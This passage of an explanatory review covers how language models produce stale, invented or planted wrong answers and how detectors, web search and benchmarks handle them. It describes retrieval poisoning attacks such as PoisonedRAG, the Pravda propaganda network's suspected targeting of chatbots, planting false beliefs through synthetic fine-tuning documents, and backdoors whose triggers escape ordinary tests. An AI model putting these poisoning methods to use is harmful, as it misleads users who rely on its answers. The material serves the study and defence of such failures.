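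The drift probe's weights were also nearly perpendicular to those of the probes for correctness and uncertainty, with cosines of at most 0.09 in absolute value, where zero means perpendicular. This alone proves little, because two random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers therefore removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and retrained the drift probe. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.002. All of these probes are linear (they add up weighted activations), so they could have missed a more complicated relationship between staleness and confidence.

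### Stale or invented?

A separate provenance probe distinguished stale recall from what Elbadry and colleagues call confabulation, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. Both groups contain wrong answers about changed facts, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting that a fact had changed. This result is the best evidence so far that a small model's activations contain information about where a wrong answer came from.

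For some models, the figures are based on few examples. Qwen 2.5 gave only 18 stale-recall answers in the dataset, so testing on a fifth of the facts would include about four of them, and its AUROC of 0.89 has a margin of error of 0.11. The comparison leaves out obsolete-current answers, the simplest kind of stale answer. It covers directors who had left before the cutoff, but not Brandt, who was still in office then. Some of the unmatched names may also not be invented.

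This information barely shows in how the model produces the answer. When the researchers traced how much each layer raised the score of the chosen name, the patterns for stale and unmatched answers had an average correlation of 0.94. To test whether models use such information, they computed another direction in the activations, the average difference between stale and correct answers about heads of government. Removing it changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2 and fewer than 10 percent in three other models. Adding it made the outdated name less likely in all five models they tested. They conclude that a model's activations reflect the competition between holders, but that the model doesn't use the result when it answers. But this direction had almost nothing in common with the drift probe's, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a model uses the information the drift probe detects.

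### Which answers should someone check?

Checking every answer against a dated source would find the stale ones without a probe, but it takes time and money. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that can check only 20 percent of questions and chooses those with the highest scores. The table shows the share of outdated answers each method found.

| How the system chose what to check | Outdated answers found |
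|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

The drift probe did best but still missed more than a third. It also requires the model's activations and a set of facts with known histories for training, but it doesn't need an exact cutoff date. When the researchers assumed they knew the date only to within a year either way, and discarded the facts this made ambiguous, the average AUROC on the 18 relations fell from 0.882 to 0.840.

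Someone who can only use a commercial chatbot could rely on the past rate of change, which comes from public records. If the service returns probabilities, they could also use the entropy of the first token. Choosing which answers to check by entropy turned up more than twice as many outdated ones as choosing at random, so low confidence has some use for finding stale answers despite its poor AUROC for changed facts.

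The system can't tell from a high drift score whether the model has also learned the new answer. If it has, adding a date to the question might be enough to get it. Hossain and colleagues tried to detect those cases automatically, but their most permissive setting found only 3 to 23 percent of them. In most cases the system would have to get the answer from somewhere else. The simulation skipped this step by supplying the correct name for every question it checked, but a real system would have to find a current source and use it correctly.

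## Does letting a model search the web remove these failures?

A web search could correct any of the three wrong names for the museum's director if it returned a current staff page and the model used it. The system, often the model itself, first decides whether the question needs a search. A search engine or document store then fetches the pages that best match the question, and the model writes its answer with those pages in its input.

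When a system doesn't search the web, it answers from the model's weights and can still make every error described so far. A staleness probe could help it decide when to search. But each failure can also occur in a similar form when the system does search. The fetched pages may include one that someone published to promote Keller, or an old one that names Brandt. The model may also read an accurate history of the museum that names no director and still answer "Doyle".

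The usual way of fetching documents does little to keep out false or old ones. As *TRIS* (2026) describes it, the system converts the question q and each document d into lists of numbers, then fetches the k documents with the highest similarity

s(q, d) = sim(f_Q(q), f_D(d))

where f_Q and f_D are the programs that do the converting. The lists mainly capture what a text is about. "Keller directs the Northmoor Museum" and "Osei directs the Northmoor Museum" therefore match the question about equally well, and so does a page about Brandt from 2019.

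### How many planted documents does an attacker need?

Retrieval poisoning plants text in the documents that a system searches and leaves the training data untouched. In the PoisonedRAG experiment, Zou and colleagues picked a false answer to each target question and added passages supporting it to a large collection of Wikipedia text. *Divide and Doubt* (2026), which reuses their set-up, lists two such collections, of 2,681,468 and 5,233,329 passages. According to *TRIS*, five planted passages per question, or about one in 536,000 in the smaller collection, were enough for an attack success rate above 90 percent.

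A large collection of documents offers little protection against planted passages because the model sees only the top few search results. Unlike a false claim in training data, a planted passage only needs to rank among those results, and five such passages could fill most of them.

The researchers put their passages straight into the collection. An attacker targeting web search has to get a page indexed and ranked above competing pages, so the 90 percent figure doesn't carry over to commercial chatbots. But a planted page can affect answers without any training, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that such a page can keep affecting later questions and sessions.

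The operator of a document store can delete a planted page once it is found, which is much easier than removing a claim from a model's weights. The survey also describes defences that control where documents come from, filter the fetched passages, or limit their influence on the answer. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) tests two filters against PoisonedRAG and reports that the filters brought performance close to the original system's.

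### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state media and similar sources in dozens of languages. By early 2025 it had about 150 sites. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) argues that the network's real targets are AI systems.

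NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own test in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and reached a different conclusion. They put each of 13 questions to four chatbots, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three were about widely debunked claims, and five were closely based on obscure stories on Pravda sites.

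| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Tested April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12.4%) | 34 (8.2%) |

The studies' results differ much more on false answers than on links. Part of the gap probably comes from the prompts, since a third of NewsGuard's were deliberate attempts to obtain misinformation. Wording may also matter. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's app. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it and recorded no links to Pravda in the answers (appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, 2025).

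Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, and that it mixed answers repeating a claim with answers flagging it as disinformation. NewsGuard had a separate category for answers that refuted the claim, but it counted answers that repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious as misinformation.

All 34 links in the academic test came from NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones, and none from the widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is usually a data void, a subject on which reliable pages are scarce, and that there is little sign of successful manipulation. The evidence for data voids is fairly good, though it rests on only 13 questions. It is weaker evidence against manipulation, because a propagandist who wants to be found has good reason to choose a subject that nobody else covers.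 *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes data voids as a possible target of hostile states for this reason, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a void artificially.

Links to Pravda also can't account for most of the 21 false answers in the academic test. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini gave about 14 of the false answers, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. The other false answers may have come from different web pages, from training data or from the model accepting the question's premise. A link shows that the search returned a page, but it isn't evidence that the network's claims have entered a model's weights.

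### Newer audits of chatbots with search

The network has since grown to nearly 300 sites. In another NewsGuard audit, *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) report that the network published 6.3 million articles in 2025. In April 2026 they tested the free version of Claude on ten pro-Kremlin claims. It repeated them in three of 20 answers to prompts typical of ordinary users, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In one answer, it confirmed the claim that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying while crossing the river Tisza to avoid the draft, and linked to a Pravda site.

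Marchl and colleagues call this a sharp increase, because Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources only 4 percent of the time in earlier audits. But the 15 percent rate comes from only 20 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent, and the rise could be due to chance.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports more favourable results from a broader test in July 2026. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. They asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. On average, the chatbots correctly refuted the story about three-quarters of the time. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled.

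NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the false story, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated it. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context. The objection is fair for everyday use, because the test covers a kind of question that few users ask.

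It is hard to say whether chatbots are getting better, because results depend on which claims are circulating and vary widely between NewsGuard's regular audits. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives the combined share of false answers and non-answers as 25 percent, down from 40 percent in June. Chatbots refuted the false claims in the other 75 percent of answers, about the same share as in NPR's test a year later. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

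### More answers, right and wrong

Search also gives a model material for an answer when it might otherwise have declined. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. Chatbots adopted live web search between those dates, and over the same period non-answers fell from 31 percent to zero while false answers rose from 18 to 35 percent.

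The title mentions only the errors, but the same figures imply that correct refutations also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. Of the answers that took a position, 26 percent were wrong in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. Users therefore got more correct answers but had more reason to doubt any given answer. The models and the false claims also changed over that year, so search may not be responsible for the whole shift.

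### What happens when old and new pages turn up together?

The web contains many outdated pages, even without anyone planting them to mislead. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured their effect with a benchmark built from monthly copies of Wikipedia. Software compared successive copies and turned factual changes into questions with both a current and an outdated answer. The benchmark has 96,124 questions, and the researchers tested three open models from 2024 on 10,000 of them. They told the models the current date, labelled each passage with the date of its last change, and instructed the models to prefer the newest information.

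Each model's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong or misleading ones. In the comparison below, the model always received seven passages, one of which gave the current answer. In the second condition, another passage gave the outdated answer. The remaining passages were on related subjects.

| Model | Score without an outdated passage | Score with one outdated passage | Wrong answers, without and with |
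|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 63.9 | 4.6% and 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 49.2 | 6.0% and 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.2 | 33.4 | 4.6% and 20.9% |

A single outdated passage lowered the models' scores by between 24 and 37 points, even though they were also given the correct answer with a later date. Unrelated passages did much less harm. Increasing their number from two to six lowered the scores by at most four points.

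The order of the passages mattered too, and no order suited every model. The table shows results with the most relevant passages first. Putting the newest first raised the largest model's score from 63.9 to 75.1 but lowered Qwen's from 33.4 to −2.8, meaning Qwen gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Filtering search results by date removes many outdated documents, but also some current ones. In one test, the search engine held both old and current versions of articles. When it ignored dates, an outdated document reached the top five results for 88 percent of questions, and a current one for 87 percent. Favouring newer documents cut the outdated share to 50 percent but also cut the current share to 70 percent, which left the model without a current document for three questions in ten.

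Finding only an outdated page was worse than finding nothing useful. The models tended to admit that they didn't know when the search returned neither the old version nor the current one, but they often gave the old answer confidently when it returned only the old version.

Newer models may handle dates better than these three. The benchmark is also artificial, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, because its outdated documents are earlier versions of the same articles and closely resemble the current ones. Old pages on the open web vary much more.

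### Do the cited pages support the answer?

A model can also read good pages and write a claim that isn't in them. This is hallucination in the older sense, and a tester can check for it without knowing whether the claim is true.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches. A summary appeared for 13.7 percent of them, and for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. The researchers split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the pages the summary cited.

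The cited pages did not support 11.0 percent of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0 percent of all claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7 percent, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4 percent. Only 41.9 percent of the summaries had support for every claim.

The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower. The researchers did not read cited pages on social media and video sites, and some of those pages may have contained the missing support. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather forecasts also caused false alarms, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8 percent.

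Better sources would not necessarily solve the problem, since Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the quality of the cited sites and whether they supported the claims. Under this test, an accurate summary of a Pravda article counts as supported, and a correct statement that the model recalled from training counts as unsupported if no cited page mentions it.

One answer can combine both faults. Claude's answer about the Tisza linked to the Pravda page and to an article by the Russian state outlet RT. The RT article gave a total of 45 deaths, not 450 a month.

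### What search fixes and what testers have to add

Search helps most with stale knowledge. The factual changes in Ouyang and colleagues' benchmark come from Wikipedia edits made between June and November 2024, after the training data for the Llama models ended, so those models could not have learned most of the new answers. The largest model answered about 93 percent of the questions correctly when given the current passage without an outdated one, and about 80 percent when given both. Retraining can't match search for very recent changes, but the benefit depends on the search returning the current page.

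The evidence on whether search reduces invented answers is less direct. Between 5 and 11 percent of the claims in Google's summaries lacked support, but nobody has measured how many false claims the same model would have made about the same subjects without searching. An accurate web page might override a falsehood planted in the training data, but none of these studies tested a poisoned model with search switched on.

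Search can also cause errors that the model would not have made without it. A model trained in 2026 might correctly answer that Osei runs the museum, but answer "Brandt" after fetching an old page. Someone who wanted it to answer "Keller" could publish a false page for the search to find, without waiting for the next training run.

A test of the model without search would miss these errors, and a test of the whole system doesn't show where they arise. Suppose that a planted page reaches the model with probability r, that the model then repeats its claim with probability u, and that it would not otherwise make the claim. Then

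attack success rate = r × u

A failure rate of 10 percent could mean that the search returns the planted page for one question in ten and the model always repeats its claim, in which case better ranking would help. It could also mean that the search always returns the page and the model repeats the claim one time in ten, in which case training the model to judge its sources would help. *Divide and Doubt* therefore reports separately how many of the planted passages reach the top results. Ouyang and colleagues do the same for outdated documents, and then test the models on passages chosen in advance.

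The document collection also needs its own tests. A tester can count the versions of a page in the collection, check their ages, and add harmless false passages to a private copy of the collection to see whether the filters catch them. The test questions should include obscure subjects, because that is where planted pages have the fewest other pages to compete with, and an average over popular subjects would not show the problem.

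Results from a live system also go out of date quickly, even if nobody changes the model. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said some of its answers had changed too. To make a result reproducible, the tester has to save the fetched pages along with the answer, because a page can soon stop matching the summary that cites it, as the weather forecasts in Xu and colleagues' study show.

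## Why is one accuracy score or one detector not enough?

Imagine four models that each answer 900 of the same 1,000 factual questions correctly. The inventing model makes up answers to the other 100. The outdated model gives answers to those 100 that used to be right. The abstaining model says "I don't know" to all 100. The backdoored model also makes up 100 answers, and has a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the test.

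| | Inventing | Outdated | Abstaining | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False answers | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Correct minus false, per 100 questions | 80 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| False answers that used to be right | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted behaviour when the trigger appears | No | No | No | Yes |

A tester can identify the abstaining model by counting abstentions separately, and the outdated one by using an answer key with dates. But no scoring method can distinguish the backdoored model from the inventing one using these 1,000 answers. Adding ordinary questions hardly helps. If the trigger appears in one ordinary question in a million, a test of 1,000 questions has about a 0.1 percent chance of including it, and a tester would need about three million questions for a 95 percent chance. Ordinary benchmarks also failed to expose Alber and colleagues'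 poisoned medical models, and the shifts in truthfulness that Hughes and colleagues found are visible only in comparison with a matching clean model.

The four models also need different repairs. Training the inventing model to abstain when its confidence is low could remove many of its false answers. The same training might do little for the outdated model, which can be as confident in an old answer as in a current one. The outdated model needs newer training data or a search tool, though adding a date to the question may be enough if it has already learned the new answers. The abstaining model needs a source for the facts it lacks. If its developer instead made it answer every question, and one guess in 20 was right, its accuracy would rise to 90.5 percent, but users would receive 95 new false answers. The backdoored model needs someone to find and remove the poison or return to a clean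 version, but the accuracy score gives no sign of this.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing platform that reports separately on eight areas of safety and security. On this platform, "I do not know" passes the hallucination tests but fails the tests for over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, so the abstaining model's habit would raise one score and lower another. The paper lists no test for poisoning, so the platform could easily give the backdoored model and the inventing model the same report.

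### When the answer key goes out of date

The outdated model's score depends on the age of the answer key. If the key is as old as the model's training data, all 100 stale answers count as correct and the model scores 100 percent. A newer model that gave the current answers would lose those points. For example, SelfAware, a benchmark released in 2023, lists China as the most populous country, so the correct answer, "India", is marked wrong.

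Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured this effect on five benchmarks, using eight models released in 2023 and 2024. A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, and software searched the web for current answers in July 2025. Let y be the answer in the key, y* the answer from the web and ŷ the model's answer. The three measures are shares of the time-sensitive questions:

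drift score = share with y ≠ y*

misleading rate = share with ŷ = y* and ŷ ≠ y

alignment gap = (share with ŷ = y*) − (share with ŷ = y)

The drift score measures how much of the answer key is outdated, and the misleading rate measures how often a model loses a point for a current answer. The alignment gap is positive if the model's answers match the web more often than they match the answer key.

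| Benchmark and release year | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate across the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ, 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions, 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA, 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware, 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% |

The effect on a benchmark's overall score is smaller because most questions are not time-sensitive. GPT-4o-mini lost about 4.5 points on TruthfulQA for giving current answers, but only 0.4 points on TriviaQA.

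An outdated answer key can change a ranking even when it shifts scores by only a few points, because it does not affect all models equally. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama 3.1 8B matched the key 70.0 percent of the time and Qwen2.5 14B matched it 59.1 percent. When scored against the web answers, Qwen led by 63.8 to 57.6 percent. Across the five benchmarks, models outside the Llama family matched the web answers more often than the key in all 20 results, but Llama models did so in only eight of 20.

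Two of the drift scores don't fit the paper's other figures. GPT-4o-mini agreed with both the key and the web on about 61 percent of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, so the key and the web should disagree on at most 39 percent, not 63.8 percent. The Natural Questions score looks too low, because it would mean that GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to almost every question with an outdated key but to only 17 percent of the others. Reviewers also found that about one in ten sampled web answers was wrong, so some of the apparent drift comes from search errors.

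Outdated text in the prompt can have a similar effect to an outdated answer key. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and adding the passages lowered the alignment gap for seven of the eight models. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 4.4 to −14.9 points, so it then agreed more with the old key than with the web. Jiang and colleagues conclude that outdated passages lead models to return to old answers. This fits Ouyang and colleagues' results with outdated search results. However, BoolQ began as a reading comprehension test, in which a model is supposed to follow the passage.

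### Separate scores for separate failures

Even with an up-to-date answer key, one score can combine several kinds of failure. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 9,448 items in which each subset tests, as far as possible, only one kind of failure. The items on missing knowledge cover fictional entities, private information and news from after most of the models' cutoffs. Those on wrong knowledge cover common misconceptions and easily confused names. The reasoning items supply the facts the model needs, and the instruction items include rules such as a word limit.

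Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had almost the same average error rate, at 13.9 and 14.3 percent, but they differed in how they failed. Gemini failed twice as often as Claude on missing knowledge (12.8 percent of the time compared with 6.4 percent), while Claude broke instructions more often (15.8 percent compared with 10.9 percent). Across the 24 models tested, a model's rank on one kind of failure only roughly predicted its rank on another. The correlations between rankings were from 0.26 to 0.68, where 1 would mean the same order.

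A remedy for one failure can also make others worse. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its error rate on mathematics fell by 5.9 percentage points, but its error rates rose by 17.6 points on missing knowledge, 23.9 on wrong knowledge and 26.6 on instructions. A test of mathematics alone would have shown only the improvement. The result comes from one small model and one narrow dataset, so it doesn't show that reasoning training usually does such damage.

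PRISM would not separate the museum's three wrong names by cause. Its category for wrong knowledge includes both incorrect and outdated facts, and no subset tests poisoning. PRISM also assigns its categories to questions regardless of which model is tested. A question about 2025 news tests missing knowledge only if the model has not learned that news, and a model with a 2026 cutoff may well have.

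### Four types of error and their detectors

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, classify each error by what went wrong in the particular model. They assume that a prompt x activates several associations, which they call keys, and that each key k leads towards an answer y:

P(y | x) = Σ P(k | x) · P(y | x, k)

In one example, the model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but had no association with the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him anyway, perhaps because it associates the record label more strongly with him than with Stewart.

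An error can come from either factor in the formula, which gives four types:

| Type of error | What happens in the model | Detector that should suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Even the right key leaves the answers about equally likely | Uncertainty or activations, or an external source |
| Wrong knowledge | The right key leads to a wrong answer | An external source |
| Distraction by context | The right key would give the right answer, but the prompt favours another key | Removing keywords from the prompt |
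| Unstable inference | Several keys are about equally likely, so the answer varies | Uncertainty or activations |

In the museum example, the answer "Doyle" would usually be a case of missing knowledge. "Keller" and "Brandt" would both be cases of wrong knowledge, because the model has learned a definite answer that is now false. A backdoor would probably look like distraction, since the model knows the right name but a phrase in the prompt leads it to answer "Keller".

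Tong and colleagues built a detector for distraction. It blanks out one keyword at a time and measures the change in

m(x) = ℓ(chosen answer | x) − ℓ(rival answer | x)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the test on the rest. If the original answer was wrong, removing the misleading keyword often brings out the right answer. If it was right, removing the deciding clue tends to leave the model unsure. A classifier learns the difference from labelled examples.

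They also tested whether repetition in training data strengthens such associations. They continued training three models on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people and varied how often a shared fact appeared with each person. The more often a fact appeared with one person, the more it pushed the model towards that person's name. The effect was about ten times as strong in the Ministral model as in the Llama one.

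The next table gives each detector family's best AUROC on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. ScientistQA contains Hu, Tong and colleagues' questions about pairs of scientists, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and DROP contains questions that require calculations from a passage.

| Question set | Keyword removal | Activations | Uncertainty | External source | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
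| ScientistQA, facts known | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.593 | 0.926 | Distraction, 57.0% |
| ScientistQA, all | 0.797 | 0.657 | 0.580 | 0.987 | Missing knowledge, 43.0% |
| TriviaQA | 0.949 | 0.873 | 0.747 | 0.823 | Wrong knowledge, 47.6% |
| GSM8K | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.790 | 0.558 | Distraction, 47.1% |
| DROP | 0.919 | 0.869 | 0.765 | 0.604 | Distraction, 57.0% |

No family of detectors was best on every question set. The external checker was best on ScientistQA, where it could read full profiles of both scientists, but it was close to guessing on GSM8K. Combining detectors helped in some cases. On GSM8K, combining keyword removal with a measure of disagreement between repeated answers gave a score of 0.821, higher than either alone, but the combination brought no gain on ScientistQA.

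The idea that each type of error has its own best detector has less support. Nearly half the TriviaQA errors were wrong knowledge, which should favour checking an external source, but keyword removal did much better. Part of its advantage may come from training on labelled TriviaQA answers. Its AUROC on DROP was 0.709 when it was trained on TriviaQA, compared with 0.919 when it was trained on DROP. Each detector also has one score per question set, not one per type of error, so the match between detectors and error types is inferred from the mix of errors in each set.

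The shares of each type are uncertain too. Wrong knowledge made up 47.6 percent of the errors on TriviaQA and 5.4 percent on ScientistQA, but Tong and colleagues measured it differently on each. For TriviaQA, they compared the probabilities the model gave to a right and a wrong answer without the supporting text. For ScientistQA, they asked the model yes-or-no questions about the deciding facts. On both, they labelled an error as wrong knowledge if the probability for the right answer was below 0.25, and as missing knowledge if it was between 0.25 and 0.75. Above 0.75, the label depended on how often the model repeated its error in six more attempts. They warn that the labels describe behaviour without establishing causes, and are not strictly comparable across question sets.

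### Can a detector recognise a planted claim?

Detectors that compare repeated answers work best when the errors vary. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tested detectors separately on errors that a model repeats and on errors that change between attempts. AUROCs reached about 0.90 on changing errors, but on repeated ones semantic entropy did no better than guessing. Supervised probes also did worse on repeated errors. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports that the same question can produce a repeated error in one model and a changing error in another, so a tester can't assume that a detector's result on one model will hold for another.

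A well-learned planted claim should behave like a repeated error. No published study appears to have directly tested uncertainty detectors on claims planted in training data, so the evidence comes from similar cases. On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes models trained on data with misleading correlations, such as one between names and nationalities. The models made confident errors that followed these correlations, and existing detectors, including probes, failed to identify the errors.

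A weakly planted claim may be easier to catch. In the simplified case with 300 pages naming Keller and 100 naming Brandt, the best-fitting model answers "Keller" three-quarters of the time. The semantic entropy is then about 0.56 nats, which could be high enough for a detector to flag. Planting more pages would lower the entropy and make the claim harder to detect.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested a probe directly as part of a study of how thoroughly a model can absorb a false claim. The researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then applied a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones. For most claims, though not the most absurd, the probe tended to classify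 the planted statement as true and the real fact as false.

The researchers then tried a stricter probe on a smaller model. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims, added 20 subjects that they had not planted, and repeatedly trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. It recognised most of the planted falsehoods but missed all the false claims about events after the model's cutoff and three of the five about earlier recent events. These were the most plausible claims, and little or no text contradicted them. A false claim about an obscure museum would probably be in a similar position.

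Asking the model to check itself did not help much either. The researchers told the fine-tuned model that its training had included false information and asked it to reason from first principles, but it usually still affirmed the planted claim. These results come from heavy fine-tuning of a finished model, so a claim planted more sparsely in pretraining might be less firmly embedded and easier for a probe to detect.

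*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trains a classifier to recognise facts changed by knowledge editing. The classifier uses activations and output probabilities, and it worked on two models and four editing methods. But knowledge editing changes the weights directly, so the classifier might not recognise a claim that the model learned from ordinary-looking documents.

### What each detector can and can't find

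The table summarizes the evidence on the three failures. "Mixed errors" means the researchers did not sort the wrong answers by cause, so the figures for invented answers may include other kinds of error.

| Detector | Planted claim (Keller) | Invented answer (Doyle) | Stale answer (Brandt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Inferred: weak if the model has learned the claim well | Measured: average AUROC of 0.79 on mixed errors in one study, no better than guessing on repeated errors in another | Measured: 0.54 for finding changed facts |
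| Probes for truth or correctness | Measured: a standard probe accepts most claims, a stricter one misses the most plausible | Measured: 0.57 to 0.87 on mixed errors | Measured: 0.53 to 0.56 for finding changed facts |
| Keyword removal | Inferred: weak for a claim, possibly useful for a trigger | Measured: 0.75 to 0.95 on mixed errors | Inferred: weak if no keyword is misleading |
| Drift probe | Inferred: weak unless the fact has also changed | Inferred: weak unless the fact has also changed | Measured: 0.80 to 0.93 for finding changed facts |
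| Provenance probe | Inferred: might mistake a planted name for a former one | Measured: 0.89 to 0.99 for separating unmatched names from former ones | Measured: the same test |
| Trigger scanner | Inferred: misses a claim that has no trigger | Inferred: no use | Inferred: no use |
| External check | Measured: caught 91.9% of harmful medical content | Measured: up to 0.99 on mixed errors when the source contained the facts | Measured: recognises former office-holders in the record |

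The figures come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the detectors, but they help explain why one confidence threshold can't find all three failures. A confident answer may be correct, stale or planted. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) adds that models trained to abstain can give refusals with entropy as low as that of confident correct answers. Wang and colleagues' backdoor detector flags an unusually long run of near-certain tokens as a warning sign, whereas detectors based on semantic entropy take certainty as a sign that an answer is reliable.

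A high AUROC may also reflect how the test was built. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that simply comparing the wording of false answers and reference answers reached 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, without any information from inside a model. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stick to supplied documents, 22 detection methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The best measure can also depend on the subject. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), two measures reached 0.92 on the most severe errors in mathematics, but a different one did best on history, scoring 0.75. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends building detectors for specific, clearly defined kinds of hallucination and testing them on a dataset they were not trained on.

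### Why not check every answer against an outside source?

When a good source covers the question, there is a strong argument that checking answers against it makes sorting errors by cause unnecessary. A current staff list would show that Keller, Doyle and Brandt are all wrong, whatever the cause, and the user mainly wants the right name. The 0.987 result on ScientistQA supports this argument.

Many questions have no such source ready. Wikipedia had the answers to only 22.3 percent of the questions for which Jiang and colleagues needed current facts, and the rest required a wider web search. No reference work lists the answer to a new mathematics problem, although a calculator or a program can check the working.

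Errors in a checker's source matter more when the model being checked is usually right. Suppose a checker relies on web answers, one in ten of which is wrong, as in Jiang and colleagues' sample. If it checked the inventing model's 1,000 answers, it would flag nearly all of the 100 false ones but also about 90 of the 900 correct ones, so almost half of its flags would be wrong.

The source used to check an answer can be out of date or incomplete, and if it is the open web, it may include the same planted pages that caused the wrong answer.

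Checking every answer is expensive, so many systems search only when the model seems unsure. These systems therefore share the weakness of confidence detectors. When Elbadry and colleagues simulated such a system, confidence detectors missed many more stale answers than the drift probe did. An external check therefore works better with a detector suited to the failure, at least when there isn't enough money or time to check every answer.

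A check can also examine only behaviour that occurs, so it cannot find the backdoor if the test leaves out the trigger. Checking every answer in live use would catch the name Keller when the trigger appeared, but a backdoor that inserts insecure code or runs a harmful command may not produce a factual claim to look up.

The same problem can arise with a false claim that has no trigger. In Tian and Rizoiu's game about capitals, the model answered direct questions about some facts correctly, but its decisions still leaned towards the planted answer. A tester therefore also has to check the decisions that depend on a fact.

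## How can the cause of one wrong answer be found?

An investigator with only one wrong answer has no error rate to study, but can ask the model more questions and look for the answer's source. The procedure below combines tests that researchers have mostly tried separately on large sets of answers. No published study appears to have tested the whole procedure. Each step makes some causes more likely and others less likely, but few steps can identify the cause alone.

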